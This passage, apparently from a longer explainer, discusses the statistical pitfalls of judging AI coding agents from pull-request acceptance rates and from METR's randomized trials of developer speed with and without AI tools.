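Public code projects do record part of what happens next. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which someone can merge or close. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Later analyses mostly use a subset of 33,596 from 2,807 projects that at least 100 people have starred, or bookmarked. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so even the papers from 2026 describe agents from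 mid-2025.

The acceptance rate depends heavily on which pull requests an analyst counts. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives average rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot on the full subset. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) kept only closed, permissively licensed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Among those 7,156 pull requests, Codex's rate was 77.9% and Copilot's was 68.0%, a lead of 10 points instead of 38. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests (61%) were merged in repositories with at least 500 stars.

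Acceptance also varies with the type of task. Pinna and colleagues found rates of 82% for documentation, 66% for new features and 55% for performance improvements. The agents had different mixes of work. New features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, while bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's. Comparing agents within each task type changes some rankings. Devin's overall rate was 16 points below Codex's, but it was ahead on test tasks, 64.7% to 59.6%, though this difference was not statistically significant. Codex's lead on bug fixes, 83.0% to 45.6%, was statistically significant.

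The 37-point gap between Codex and Devin on bug fixes is wider than the 29-point gap between the task types with the highest and lowest acceptance rates, although the researchers call task type a dominant factor in acceptance. Task type is also not the same as difficulty, since maintainers may review documentation less strictly than code.

Whether an agent's pull request succeeds also depends on the repository. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, estimates that differences between repositories account for about a quarter of the variation in whether agents' pull requests fail, after adjusting for the type and size of the change, the agent, and the repository's popularity, language and activity. In 280 repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, the variance in rejection between repositories was 2.4 times as large for agents as for people (95% interval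 1.7 to 3.5). An agent used mostly in repositories that reject few pull requests will therefore look better than it would elsewhere.

Merges don't always reflect a judgement of the code, either. In the same subset, 58% of agent pull request merges happened within six minutes of opening. Russo also found that repository owners or members had launched 44% of agent pull requests in his comparison, so some of those merges were probably developers accepting their own agent's work. Rejections are ambiguous too. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-labelled sample in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. Of these causes, only failing builds or tests are much evidence about the agent.

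### When each correction changes the answer

In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much an observational result can change as analysts add controls. They asked whether projects merge agents' pull requests more often when a tag names a co-author, usually a person. Across all five agents, the merge rate was 53.8% with the tag and 79.8% without it, so human help seemed to lower the merge rate.

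Most of this came from Codex, which supplied 65% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and rarely used the tag. Within four of the five agents, tagged pull requests did better. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. For the two agents with the largest gaps, the researchers then narrowed the comparison further:

| Comparison | Copilot: advantage with the tag | Devin: advantage with the tag |
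|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 41.2 points | 33.5 points |
| Same agent and repository | 36.2 | 1.6 |
| Also adjusted for the number of commits (saved changes) | 24.4 | – |
| Same agent and repository, several commits only | 4.8 | – |

Comparing pull requests within the same repository removed nearly all of Devin's gap. Much of Copilot's gap came from unfinished work, since more than half of its untagged pull requests were drafts. The last figure includes only 38 untagged Copilot pull requests, and the analysis could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more, so human help may still have an effect.

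The number of commits is also an awkward control, because if a person helps by adding commits, holding their number fixed removes part of the effect of the help. A good control describes the situation before the factor under study could affect it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) follows this rule when it adjusts for how receptive a repository is. It uses the share of earlier agent pull requests that the repository had merged, counting only decisions made before the new pull request opened.

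### What unrecorded difficulty does

Stratifying and reweighting can correct only for what someone has recorded. Return to the company with two systems, and suppose that its records label each task easy or hard but get a quarter of each kind wrong. The stronger system's "easy" group then contains 15 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, while the weaker system's contains 60 easy and 5 hard. An analyst who compares within each label and reweights to an even mix gets:

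| Accuracy of the difficulty labels | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 67% | 80% |
| 75% | 69% | 77% |
| 90% | 73% | 72% |
| 100% | 77.5% | 65% |

When the difficulty labels are right 75% of the time, the weaker system still appears to be ahead. When they are right 90% of the time, the two systems look almost equal, although the stronger one's true lead is 12.5 points. Labels such as "bug fix" or "new feature" are surely a much poorer guide to difficulty than this.

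Comparing outcomes within the same user or repository controls for whatever stays constant about that person or project, even if nobody recorded it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites an earlier study that found Claude Code's pull requests were less likely to succeed than human ones from the same authors and projects. Differences between authors cannot explain this result, but each author still chose which changes to give to Claude Code. If they delegated the tedious or speculative ones, the comparison would understate Claude Code's competence.

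Adding controls can also change a result without identifying its cause. In the March edition of the Economic Index, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 points higher than newer users. Comparing the two groups within narrowly defined tasks reduced the gap to about 3 points, and adding controls for model, country and type of use raised it to about 4. The remaining gap might mean that people learn to use Claude better. But Anthropic points out that early adopters may differ from later ones, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before the sample was taken.

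How people choose tasks affects the direction of the remaining bias. If staff send the harder tasks under each label to the stronger system, the corrected comparison still understates that system's lead. But if they also hold back tasks they expect it to fail, this inflates its success rate, and the records do not show which effect is larger.

### Assigning the AI at random

Random assignment removes the link between a task's difficulty and the system that gets it. If the company drew lots to decide which system got each of its 200 tasks, each system would get about as many easy tasks as hard ones. Their expected success rates would be 77.5% and 65%, even if nobody had recorded difficulty.

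METR used this approach to test whether AI makes programmers faster. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's (2026) account of the follow-up.

The developers chose and described each task before it was randomly assigned, so harder tasks were no more likely to end up in one group than the other. The difference in time is therefore the average effect of allowing these developers to use the AI tools of early 2025 on these tasks. That effect includes time spent writing prompts, waiting and checking the results, and it does not measure what the AI could do alone.

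METR (2025) worried that readers would take the result to mean that AI tools are not generally capable or useful, especially since its own tests had shown AI systems completing tasks that take people one to two hours. Both findings can be true because the tests measure whether a system can finish a task by itself, while the trial measured whether AI saved time for people who already knew the code. A tool could greatly help someone new to the code and still slow down the people who maintain it.

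### When developers hold tasks back

In August 2025, METR began a second trial, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable estimates of the true effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

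One developer admitted to avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has four such tasks and six others that take 2 hours either way. If the developer submits only the six, the trial will correctly show that AI makes no difference on those tasks. But across all ten tasks, AI would have cut the total from 92 hours to 20. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up.

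Choices made after tasks are randomly assigned cause a different problem, because they make the two groups unequal. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to that condition. If people drop the hardest tasks only when they cannot use AI, the remaining tasks in that group are easier, and the trial understates how much AI helped, even on the tasks it included. Developers also reported that the quality of their work sometimes differed between the two conditions, and that it was hard to time a task when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

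METR is considering several other designs. Short, intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to agree to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would deter more people from joining and make effects harder to detect. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves so that developers couldn't withhold the ones where AI helps most, but the result would then apply to tasks that may differ from those people choose to bring to AI.
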